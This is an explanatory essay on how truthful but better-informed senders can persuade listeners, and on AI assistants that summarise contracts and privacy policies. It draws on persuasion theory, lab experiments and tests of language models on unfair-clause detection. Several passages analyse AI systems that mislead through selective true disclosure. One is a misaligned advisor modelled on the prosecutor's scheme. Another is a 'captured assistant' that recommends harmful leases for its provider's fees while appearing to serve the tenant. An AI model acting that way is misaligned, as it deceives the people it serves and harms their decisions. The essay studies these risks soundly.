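# AI Assistants That Help People Read, Check and Question What More Capable Senders Tell Them

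## What a truthful sender can make a rational listener believe

People often make decisions based on what someone better informed tells them. A patient relies on what a drug company publishes, a borrower on the terms a bank sets out, and an engineer, increasingly, on an AI system's report of its own work. Fraud law can deter the better-informed side from lying, and developers can train AI systems to avoid falsehoods, but the sender can still choose which true things to say and at what length. A *listener's assistant* is an AI tool meant to partly offset this advantage by examining a message for its recipient before they decide. It might reduce a contract to the clauses relevant to a choice, look for flaws in an argument, or warn that a conversation has become manipulative.

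How much people need such a tool depends on how much a sender can sway them while saying only true things. Economic theory has a fairly precise answer for the special case of a listener who reasons perfectly. The answer is partly reassuring, because there are mathematical limits, called *persuasion bounds*, on how far a truthful sender can move that listener's beliefs or actions.

The *sender* knows more than the listener and chooses what to disclose. It can be a company, a person or an AI system. The *listener* (economists say "receiver") hears the disclosure and must decide what to do. The listener's probability for a claim is the *prior* before the message and the *posterior* after it. A rational listener gets from the prior to the posterior by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely this message would have been if that possibility were true. The listener then takes the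 action with the best expected result.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that repeats a false rumour it has absorbed is honest but not truthful. An auditor can check truthfulness by comparing statements with the world, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and for many systems it is unclear what that would mean. A system that gains from stating a falsehood could also meet a standard of honesty by coming to believe the falsehood. For these reasons Evans and colleagues favour a narrow standard of truthfulness. Under it, a system must avoid falsehoods, but it is almost always allowed to stay silent and is not responsible for what a particular listener concludes. A sender can therefore meet this standard and still mislead people with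 true statements. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid that too, but they place it under a broader notion of truthfulness that they consider too vague to enforce precisely.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model of how a truthful sender can persuade a rational listener. A prosecutor wants convictions. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of error, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, so he never says anything false. But he chooses how to investigate, which means deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor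 chose.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If he orders an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. He can do better with a blurrier one. The best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for 3 in 7 of the innocent. For 100 defendants it works out like this:

| Outcome of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's posterior for guilt | Verdict |
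|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit all 40 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is still correct, because a defendant the investigation implicates is guilty with probability 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then convicts. The prosecutor could make her strictly prefer conviction by clearing slightly more of the innocent, while giving up very few convictions.) If the investigation implicated any more innocent people, that probability would drop below 0.5 and she would convict no one. The scheme works because the judge would have acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor therefore loses nothing when a defendant is completely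 cleared, and each clearance makes the remaining findings of guilt more credible.

### The general limit

The 60 percent follows from a simple bound. The listener's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she expected the next message to raise her confidence on average, she should already be more confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some investigation.

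Now let *p* be the prior for a claim, and let *h* be the chance that the message lifts the posterior to *q* or higher. Those cases contribute at least *h* × *q* to the average, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. So *p* ≥ *h* × *q*, which gives

*h* ≤ *p* / *q*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, the judge convicts at most 60% of the time, and the prosecutor achieves that maximum. A judge who required a 0.9 probability of guilt would convict at most a third of the time.

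The same bookkeeping bounds how often a *false* claim gets through. Whenever the posterior is at least *q*, the claim is false at most (1 − *q*)/*q* times as often as it is true, so the share of false cases in which the listener ends up believing the claim to degree *q* is at most

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*].

If the judge's threshold is 0.5, the prosecutor can get 3/7 of innocent people convicted. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts this to about 5 percent, so a demanding standard of proof gives much more protection.

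The bound is much weaker when the sender wants the listener to believe something she already thinks is likely. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is 80 percent likely to be safe and will use it once she is 95 percent sure. The seller can then persuade her to use it up to 84 percent of the time by the *p*/*q* limit, and the second formula allows up to 21 percent of the dangerous products through. A sender can therefore reassure a listener more easily than it can convince her of an accusation, and many of the disclosures people worry about are reassurances.

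For more complicated cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a graphical method. They plot the sender's expected payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never dips below the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can get. The prosecutor's payoff is zero for beliefs below 0.5 and one from 0.5 up, so the curve rises in a straight line from zero at a belief of 0 to one at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

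These limits come mostly from the listener's knowledge of the sender's policy, not from the sender's inability to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's gain in their model is at least as large as in any other communication game, including cheap-talk games, where the sender can lie without penalty. Dughmi and Xu (2016) explain why in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. A signal has no content beyond the posterior it produces in a listener who knows the sender's policy. If the prosecutor announced "guilty" in every case, a judge who knew this would learn nothing from the word and would keep her prior. Truthfulness still matters because it gives the sender's statements a fixed meaning to start from and lets the listener draw conclusions from what the sender leaves out.

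### Reading silence

The prosecutor could decide what to find out, but many senders already know the facts, and the listener knows that they do. An older branch of the theory covers this situation, assuming that the sender discloses voluntarily and that anything disclosed can be verified. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) states the usual rule that a message is a set of possible states of the world, which must include the true one. A sender whose box holds fifty apples may therefore say "The box holds at least three apples" or say nothing at all.

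Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely. The seller knows the grade and can prove it for free, and the buyer pays according to the grade she expects. If all sellers kept quiet, she would expect the average, 5.5, so sellers of grades 6 to 10 would do better by proving their grade. Once they do, only sellers of grades 1 to 5 are silent, and the buyer expects a 3 from them. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 then prove their grade too, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 2, so sellers of grade 3 do the same. The average is now 1.5, so sellers of grade 2 also prove theirs. Only sellers of grade 1 have nothing to gain by doing so, and the buyer concludes that a silent seller's product is grade 1.

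*Sceptical inference* means treating what a sender leaves out as evidence that it is unfavourable to the sender. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that this works even against a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Being vague does not help the monopolist. If he says there are at least six apples in the box, the buyer concludes there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant.

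So a seller who knows the facts gains nothing from his choice of words, while the prosecutor, who makes his choice before he knows them, doubles his convictions. A sender who can avoid learning something therefore keeps an advantage that he would lose to a sceptical listener if he had already learned it.

Full disclosure is also fragile, because Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can detect withholding, which in effect means she can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. His model drops Milgrom's assumption, since a manager may have no information and cannot prove that he has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that full disclosure fails for the same reason in several later models.

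In the grade example, a little doubt about whether the seller knows the grade is enough to stop the process early. Suppose one seller in ten never had the product tested, and untested products average 5.5. Sellers who know they have grade 1 or 2 then stay silent, because the buyer can't tell them from untested sellers, and a buyer who reasons correctly expects a grade of about 2.9 from anyone who says nothing. If half the sellers are untested, those with grades 1 to 4 all stay silent, and the buyer expects about 4.6.

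Costs have a similar effect. Suppose proving a grade costs the seller the equivalent of two grades. Sellers of grades 1 to 4 can then all stay silent, because the listener expects a silent seller's grade to be 2.5 on average, and the seller of a 4 would net only 2 by disclosing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that ignorance and cost are the same obstacle, a disclosure cost that the listener cannot see. If that cost is the same for every seller, this is the ordinary cost model, and if it is zero for some sellers and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's model.

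They also show that full disclosure can survive when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common claim. This can happen when very bad outcomes are frequent enough that silence looks damaging and senders will pay to avoid it. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), by contrast, any positive cost of certification rules out full disclosure. The sender's secret is how old its information is, and the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as the information gets older, so senders with stale enough information all stay silent. Roughly, full disclosure depends on whether a sender gains more by distinguishing itself from slightly worse senders than it pays to do so.

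Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' voluntary earnings forecasts. A substantial share of the forecasts were bad news, which models with a single known cost rule out. They estimated that costs are high on average and vary a good deal between firms. An investor therefore has to guess why a firm is silent as well as what its results are.

Milgrom also considered a rational buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. She still doesn't learn whether they are much worse. An assistant that raised *k* would get more information from the same seller, even though the buyer already reasons correctly.

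### What the listener gets out of it

The bounds guarantee that a rational listener who knows the sender's policy does no worse, on average, by listening than by ignoring the sender. For each message, she picks the action that is best given her posterior, and the action she would have taken without any message is always among her options.

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge at that minimum. Without any evidence, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so she is again right in 70 cases, but she also sends 30 innocent people to prison. Her average accuracy is also a poor guide to any one defendant's case, since half of her convictions are wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in commerce. A firm designing a product trial does best with one that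 sorts customers into those who are sure the product is not for them and those who are just barely willing to buy. The buyers end up no better off than if they had not bought the product, and the firm keeps the whole surplus.

A sender with a conflict of interest sometimes still does best to reveal everything. In another of their examples, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician who wants the best policy. If the lobbyist's preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, his best choice is a study that reveals everything, however extreme the policy his group leans towards. If it depends on them only weakly, he does best to commission nothing.

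*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) bounds the listener's expected score in a case meant to represent a misaligned AI system advising a person. The AI knows the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions, while the person knows only the prior. The person scores a point for every correct answer, and the AI scores a point for every "yes" the person gives, correct or not. The prosecutor's problem is the case *n* = 1. Let R₀ be the person's expected score from the prior alone. By the main theorem, when the AI uses a scheme that is best for itself, the person's expected score is at most (*n* + R₀)/2. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the questions right on average, so this bound is at most 3/2 of R₀.

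The proof has two steps. First, on any single question, the person's point and the AI's point add up to at most 2 when the true answer is yes and at most 1 when it is no, so the more the AI scores, the lower the person's maximum score. Second, the AI can always guarantee itself a good score. It draws a decoy set of answers at random from the prior, shows the person both the decoy and the real set, and truthfully says that one of them is real. The person cannot tell which, so "yes" is at least as good a guess as "no" on every question where either set has a yes. The AI's best scheme must score at least as well as this one, which limits the person's score.

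The figure 3/2 is an upper limit on the listener's benefit, so the person comes out at most 50 percent ahead. Full disclosure would give a perfect score of *n*, and (*n* + R₀)/2 is the midpoint between R₀ and *n*. With a sender of this kind, the listener therefore gets at most half of the available improvement, even under whichever of the sender's best schemes is best for the listener. The listener is guaranteed only R₀, the score they could have had by ignoring the AI.

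When the questions are statistically independent, the listener gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's scheme on each question separately. The listener can gain only when the answers are correlated, because one message then affects beliefs about several questions and the AI cannot make each answer as vague as it would like. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-question example in which the listener's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. The maximum ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5, but they leave its exact value open. If the answers are nearly independent, the possible gain is small.

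### What the listener has to know and do

All of this assumes, as Dughmi and Xu state, that the listener knows the policy the sender has committed to for deciding what to disclose, and that she is rational and Bayesian, meaning she computes the posterior correctly and acts on the result. It also assumes that she starts from the same prior as the sender.

Knowledge of the policy is probably the most demanding of these. Without it, a sender who says nothing false can persuade the listener more often than the persuasion bound allows and leave her worse off than if she had ignored him. A variation on the courtroom example shows how. Suppose a forensic test always matches a guilty defendant and matches an innocent one 5 percent of the time. The prosecutor runs twenty independent tests and, whenever at least one matches, truthfully shows the judge a single match. For an innocent defendant, the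 chance of at least one match in twenty is 64 percent. A judge who knows this routine puts the probability of guilt at 40 percent after seeing the match, and acquits. A judge who thinks he ran one test puts it at 90 percent, and convicts. This second judge will convict about 75 defendants in every 100, while the persuasion bound allows only 60. She will be right in only 55 cases, compared with 70 if she had ignored the prosecutor.

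The other conditions can also fail unnoticed. A judge who knows about all twenty tests still has to do the calculation, and then acquit when the result is 40 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms listeners in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

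## Where real listeners fall short and what an assistant must supply

Suppose 30 percent of the leases in a city contain a clause that would seriously harm the tenant, such as one that makes her pay for structural repairs. Each lease has 120 clauses, and the tenant reads only the 12 about rent, deposit and dates. The landlord knows which clauses tenants read and puts any harmful one elsewhere. Nothing in the lease is false, and the harmful clause is there in full. If the tenant assumes the clauses she skipped are harmless, she puts the risk at 0 when it is 30 percent.

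Suppose the tenant wants to be 90 percent sure that a lease is harmless before she signs. Under the persuasion bounds, a rational tenant with that standard would sign at most 78 percent of all leases and at most 26 percent of the harmful ones, but this tenant signs every lease.

This happens when a listener is too optimistic about whatever she has not read, heard or worked out. Skipping clauses is not enough to cause it. A tenant who read the same 12 clauses but put the risk at 30 percent would be a rational listener with little information. She would refuse to sign until she knew more, and the bounds would hold for her.

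### Unread text

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) tested how much people read by inviting 500 Americans aged 50 and over to join a fictitious social network, supposedly to evaluate it before its launch. On the sign-up page, participants could open the privacy policy first or agree to it and join immediately, and 388 joined without opening it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which were 4,741 words long and would take 16 to 27 minutes to read. Half of the participants spent less than 32 seconds on them.

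The terms required every user to give the company a kidney, with surgery within six months at the user's expense. Eighty-three percent agreed, and four people mentioned the clause when the researchers asked about concerns. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 543 undergraduates, the terms required a first-born child instead. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* that 98 percent missed the planted clauses.

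These figures probably overstate slightly how many people missed the kidney clause. The researchers counted anyone who did not mention it as having missed it, which would include people who saw it and took it for a joke. Participants also knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had little at stake. The reading times are stronger evidence. People who rejected the terms spent no longer reading them than people who accepted, so most of them were probably not reacting to the clause either.

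People also seem to misjudge how much they read. In another part of the same survey, participants said they spent around 15 minutes on the privacy policies of real networks when they signed up. If they believe that, they may not see why they need an assistant.

Not reading can be a sensible choice. Reading the two documents would have taken at least 42 minutes, a long time just to join a social network. An assistant could make reading quick enough to be worthwhile, but people would still have to deal with what the sender leaves out.

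### Silence and length

Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, 2015) tested whether people are sceptical when a sender withholds information. They had 324 people play 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or leave the message blank. The listener then guessed the number. Listeners earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

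If listeners were sceptical enough, senders would report every number from 2 upwards, and a blank would mean 1. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time, but 2s only 45 percent of the time. They gained by hiding a 2 because listeners without feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when they saw a blank. Based on the reporting rates, the true average behind a blank was about 1.7. In a variant with numbers from 1 to 10, listeners guessed 3.4 on average, while the true average was 2.6.

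The listeners were mostly wrong about the senders' policy. After the last round, the researchers asked listeners how often senders had reported each number. The listeners knew that senders hardly ever reported a 1, but those without feedback thought senders reported about 27 percent of 2s, when they actually reported more than 40 percent. These listeners therefore overestimated the chance that a blank hid a 2 or a 3, and their guesses were consistent with that belief.

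Multiplying the stakes by ten did not reduce the listeners' percentage losses, and showing them a table of how often senders had reported each number did not improve their guesses. Telling them the true number after every round did work, and by the last 15 rounds those listeners hardly overestimated. A tenant doesn't get that training, because she signs a lease only every few years and may find out about a bad clause long afterwards or never.

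A sender can also disclose everything but make it tedious to use. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), 294 participants played 30 rounds of a game in which the sender had to disclose a number from 1 to 10. The sender could choose to have the computer split it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. In each round, the listener had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the number, and then learned the true number.

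Most senders whose secret number was 9 or 10 sent it as a single number, while most with a 1 or a 2 chose the maximum of 20 numbers. The median guess was right for every secret number, but mistakes favoured the sender when the number was low. For example, listeners guessed 2.2 on average when it was 1. Listeners' losses shrank with practice but did not disappear, even with the kind of feedback that had worked when senders stayed silent.

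Most of these listeners knew that a long report was bad news. Asked at the end for the average number behind the longest reports, they said 2.5, below the true average of 3.6. But while playing, they had been guessing 4.2. Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains part of the difference. In a test of similar sums, 34 percent of people overestimated their own score. Someone who hurriedly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders rarely hide a 7 in a long report, but an overconfident listener trusts her answer.

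A calculator would have solved this problem completely, because the length of the report no longer matters once the listener has the exact sum. But it would not have helped a listener looking at a blank.

### Implications that are hard to compute

Some listeners have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, collect several formal models of how people depart from Bayes' rule. One of them, Grether's model, can be written for a yes-or-no question as

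posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A rational listener has α = β = 1, and a listener who neglects base rates has α below 1. The judge who knew about all twenty forensic tests, for example, should have put the probability of guilt at 40 percent. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, she puts it just above 50 percent and convicts.

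Some of these errors hurt the sender. A judge who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct probability of guilt would acquit the defendants for whom that probability is exactly 0.5 after the prosecutor's best investigation. Whether the error helps or hurts the sender, software can calculate the probability correctly once it has the right numbers.

A computer can also easily work out much of what a lease implies. One clause might define "service costs" to include structural work, and another might pass service costs on to the tenant, so the tenant would have to pay for structural work. The 120 clauses form 7,140 pairs, which a computer can compare but which are far too many for a tenant.

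Some implications are out of reach for any assistant. If someone multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, the product determines the primes, because no other pair gives it. The perfectly rational listener of the theory would know the primes immediately, but a real listener has to search for them. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, illustrate this with 39,888,977, which is 7019 × 5683. A computer factors a number of that size in an instant, but the work grows enormously as the number gets longer.

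The figures in *New RSA number factored*, about the challenge numbers that test RSA encryption, imply that factoring a 2048-bit number takes almost nine billion times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one, the record in early September 2026. AI tools are increasing the size of the numbers that can be factored. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model to factor an 896-bit number that same month. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports further progress in November, with 2048-bit keys still secure. Rumours of a larger breakthrough led 21 cryptographers to form a review group at the end of that month, but *La IA y RSA-2048* (El Folio, 2026) found no proven break. A sender who wanted the listener to know a number's prime factors could hand them over,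 and the listener could confirm them with one multiplication.

Arora and colleagues show that the same obstacle can arise in a common type of financial product, without a giant number that would look odd in a contract. A bank holds many classes of mortgages, grouped by things like region and credit score. It knows which classes are bad and will default, while buyers know only roughly how many bad classes to expect. The bank packages the mortgages into many products, each of which draws on many classes and pays out unless unusually many of its mortgages default.

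Suppose each product contains 100 mortgages and pays unless more than 65 default. In the paper's simplified model, a good mortgage defaults half the time. A product with only good mortgages fails to pay about 0.09 percent of the time, while one with 30 bad mortgages fails 45 percent of the time. If the bank spreads its bad mortgages across the products at random, they do little damage. If it concentrates them in some of the products, those products fail often, and the bank profits from buyers who paid the normal price.

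The buyer can see which classes went into which product, but not which classes are bad. He can still look for a group of classes that appears too often in some group of products. Chance would almost never produce a large pattern of this kind, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every group and refuse any portfolio that contained such a pattern. But 1,000 classes can form about 6 × 10¹³⁹ groups of 100. Some methods are faster than checking every group, but Arora and colleagues assume that none is fast enough to find a well-hidden pattern.

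That assumption is a conjecture about the densest subgraph problem, and cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme based on a variant of it. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest version of the assumption that the algorithms known at the time allowed, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would weaken their results.

The damage also depends on how the product pays out. Let *n* be the loss that uncertainty about bad mortgages causes when the bank sells its mortgages directly. With all-or-nothing products like the one above, random packaging reduces the loss well below *n*, but a hidden concentration raises it above *n*. In the more common design, where extra defaults only reduce the payout, the loss stays below *n* in both cases. It is roughly δ*n* with random packaging and √δ × *n* with a hidden concentration, where δ is a small number that depends on how many classes,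 products and mortgages there are. If δ is 0.01, a hidden concentration raises the loss from about 1 percent of *n* to about 10 percent.

A buyer who knows about this trick can avoid being fooled by paying only what a rigged portfolio is worth. But as Arora and colleagues point out in a shorter version for *Communications of the ACM*, he then undervalues the honest portfolios, and an honest bank has no simple way to prove that its portfolio is clean. If the conjecture is right, a better assistant would not solve this. Changing the product might, and they describe designs that a bank cannot rig in their simple setting.

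### What the assistant has to supply

To put a real tenant in the position of the rational listener, an assistant needs to read the whole text, work out what it implies, draw inferences from what it omits, give her a summary she can use, and serve her interests.

A clean report is strong evidence that a lease is safe only if the assistant checks most of the clauses. Suppose the harmful clause is equally likely to be anywhere in the lease and the assistant recognises it whenever it checks the right clause. Checking 12 clauses and finding nothing lowers the risk only from 30 to 28 percent, while checking 108 lowers it to 4 percent. The tenant who wants to be 90 percent sure the lease is safe can sign after a clean report if the assistant catches at least 74 percent of harmful leases. The persuasion bound lets the other 26 percent through. If the landlord knows which clauses the assistant skips,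 he can put the harmful one there, and a clean report is then no evidence that the lease is safe.

An assistant with access to a whole document can still miss relevant parts of it, because many assistants first search for relevant passages and then work only from those. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) tested six AI models on 432 questions about company filings. The models answered 47.2 percent correctly when a standard keyword search chose the passages, and 99.5 percent when they were given exactly the right passage. The questions were about figures, which are probably easier than judging whether a clause is harmful, but the results suggest that finding the right passage can be a bigger obstacle than understanding it.

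The assistant also has to do the sums, combine the clauses and update the probabilities. Its report needs to distinguish what it couldn't work out from what it checked without finding a problem. If both appear as "no problems found", the tenant will again treat the unknown as harmless.

Omissions are harder to interpret because the text doesn't contain the information the assistant needs. Suppose 30 percent of tenancies leave the tenant paying for structural repairs, and a lease doesn't mention repairs. If all landlords use a standard form that never mentions them, the risk that this tenant must pay is still 30 percent. If landlords who pay for repairs always say so and the others never mention repairs, the risk is 100 percent. If only half of the landlords who pay say so, it is 46 percent. The lease is identical in all three cases, so the assistant can't tell them apart by analysing it further.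 *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* connects naivety about omissions to the listener's failure to allow for how the sender selects what to show, and an assistant can't allow for a selection rule it doesn't know.

An assistant could try to derive the landlord's policy from his interests, as the theory of full disclosure does, but it would need to know his costs and what he knows, which are also facts from outside the lease. The theory can also be wrong about actual senders. In the experiment on silence, it predicted that a blank meant 1, but the average was about 1.7. An assistant that has seen thousands of leases and learned how those tenancies turned out would be in a much better position. It could pool the kind of feedback that corrected the listeners in the experiment, which a single tenant never gets. That advantage would come from data about landlords, which extra computing power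 would not replace.

The tenant then needs the result in a form she will read. A summary made from a text can never carry more information than the text does. Anyone who has the text could produce the summary by the same procedure and then act as a reader of the summary would, so the best decision based on the text is on average at least as good. If θ is the fact in question, *T* the text and *S* a summary made only from *T*, then

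*I*(θ; *S*) ≤ *I*(θ; *T*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality of information theory. It compares what the two texts contain, and ignores the effort of reading them. For a tenant who will read only 12 clauses, ten well-chosen lines can be worth far more than the lease. The assistant can also add knowledge of housing law or of the landlord's record, but then the limit applies to the lease and those other sources together.

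She needs only a *decision-sufficient summary*, one that leads her to the same choice as the full text would. If she is just deciding whether to sign, one word could be enough, provided the assistant knows what matters to her. A ban on pets, for example, would be decisive for only some tenants. To negotiate, she also needs to know which clause is the problem, and to check the advice, she needs the passage itself. But if the summary lists 40 doubtful clauses, she may read 12 and assume the other 28 are fine.

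A tenant who reads only the summary depends on the assistant much as she used to depend on the landlord. If the assistant's provider earns a fee for every signed lease, the assistant may end up in the prosecutor's role. Out of 100 leases, it could recommend the 70 harmless ones and 7 of the 30 harmful ones. A tenant who knew this policy would still be right to follow the advice, because 91 percent of the recommended leases (70 of 77) are harmless. If she wrongly believes that it recommends only harmless leases, it can recommend all 100. A *captured assistant* like this one serves another interest while appearing to serve hers. It may read leases extremely well, and that skill would let it choose more precisely which harmful ones to recommend.

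## Assistants that condense contracts and privacy policies

An assistant for contracts or privacy policies finds the clauses in a document and sorts them by topic. It compares each clause with a standard, such as consumer law or rival companies' terms, or with the user's situation. It then gives the user a summary, a score or answers to questions.

In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) built a privacy-policy assistant into a virtual-reality app store. It sends each app's policy to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model rates the policy red, yellow or green on ten topics, such as sensor access and user rights. Users can select a rating to get a short explanation, then ask questions by typing or speaking.

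Comparing a policy with a norm involves the most judgement. A red rating means the policy falls short of the standard in the developer's instructions to the model, but the user may care about something else.

### From classifiers to language models

Earlier assistants relied on classifiers, programs that learn to label text from examples people have labelled. CLAUDETTE, a project on unfair terms of service, relied on legal experts to judge which clauses were unfair. According to *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), the experts labelled 20,417 clauses from the contracts of 100 online platforms. They marked about one in ten as unfair, meaning that the clause created an unacceptable imbalance between the rights and obligations of the two sides. Polisis and a related chatbot, PriBot, applied similar methods to privacy policies. These tools could show icons for a policy's main features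 or find the passage relevant to a question, but Freiberger and colleagues note that they typically returned the company's own wording and left the user to interpret it.

Language models can both find and explain clauses, but they are not automatically better at judging which ones are unfair. *Text to Trust* (2025) tested five OpenAI models on CLAUDETTE's data without training them for the task. GPT-4o found 89 percent of the unfair clauses, but only 29 percent of the clauses it flagged were unfair. At those rates, if a contract had 120 clauses and 13 were unfair, GPT-4o would flag about 40, 12 of them correctly. The best of the five models, o3-mini, would flag about 28, again 12 of them correctly.

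At this rate of false alarms, GPT-4o would flag around 32 clauses in a 120-clause contract with no unfair terms. A tenant who hoped to sign after a clean report almost certainly wouldn't get one, and she would have to read the flagged clauses herself to find out whether any were unfair.

Training on labelled examples helps a lot. The usual measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a model both finds most of the unfair clauses and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o's F1 score was 44 percent. *Text to Trust* reports 89 percent for BERT, a much smaller and older model, after training on the experts' labels, and *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* reports 80 percent on unfair clauses for a legal version of BERT. The examples probably teach the model which harsh terms these experts consider unfair. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, but even a very capable one needs some way to learn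 that distinction.

*Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Kolt, 2022) reports an early test of how well a language model answers consumers' questions about contracts. Kolt wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the terms of service of 20 popular American websites, such as whether a customer can sue Zoom in a small claims court. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, answered 77 percent correctly when given the contract and 60.5 percent without it. The text therefore helped, but less than the 77 percent figure alone suggests.

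GPT-3 was right on 84 percent of questions about terms that favour the company but only 60 percent of those about terms that favour the consumer. There were 45 questions of the second kind, and Kolt wrote all of them, but the gap is probably too large to be chance. Kolt suggests that the model may have picked up a bias from its training data, since online terms mostly favour companies. An assistant with this fault would tell people that they lack rights they have. GPT-3 also did much worse when a question was hard to read, so the quality of its advice depended partly on how clearly the user could ask. Longer or more difficult contracts did not lower its accuracy.

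### Smart readers

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, law professors Arbel and Becher (2022) made the broader case for these assistants, which they call *smart readers*. They describe four uses: simplifying legal language, personalising the explanation, interpreting terms, and benchmarking a contract against others.

*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of a person buying a tablet who meets a dense clause about governing law and "severability". In a language model's simplified version, Californian law applies unless the buyer lives in the UK, in which case UK law does. When the buyer asks about severability, the model's answer is that if a court finds one part of the licence unenforceable, the rest still applies. The simplified version leaves out the exclusion of a United Nations convention on international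 sales, as a good summary should, because it would hardly ever affect someone's decision to buy a tablet.

Personalising means the assistant could explain the same clause differently to a teenager and an experienced businessperson. To benchmark a contract, the assistant scores it, shows the industry average and points to competitors with better terms. This requires information about other contracts. Benchmarking may be the most useful of the four, because consumers can rarely negotiate a standard contract but can sometimes choose another company.

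These examples show what a model could do at its best. Kolt points out that Arbel and Becher acknowledged cherry-picking them to give a sense of what the technology would soon be able to do.

Their later study, *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025), measured performance more systematically. Arbel and Becher gave consumer contracts from companies such as Netflix and Google to several language models, including ChatGPT, an early version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They prompted the models to shorten and simplify the text without losing information. On average, the results were 66.9 percent shorter, and the estimated reading time fell by 14 minutes and 41 seconds, from almost 21 minutes to about 6.

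The chapter also reports that the best model, Claude-001, turned college-level text into text a fifth-grader (about age 11) could read. The average improvement across all models was only about one and a half school grades, according to Arbel's summary of the chapter, and some models made contracts harder to read.

Arbel and Becher then had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses and compared the results with the originals. They thought most of the simplifications were helpful, but several changed or hid something important:

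| Clause | Original | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, cancellation | No refunds, to the extent the law permits | No refunds possible |
| Wall Street Journal, disputes | Arbitration, but customers can still complain to government agencies | No mention of complaints to agencies |
| Wall Street Journal, changes to terms | Changes take effect only if the company communicates them | Changes appear entirely up to the company |
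| Airbnb, data from other services | Data can include lists of friends | No mention of friend lists |
| Amazon, deliveries | The buyer bears the risk once the carrier has the goods | The goods belong to the buyer from that point, with no clear warning about the risk |

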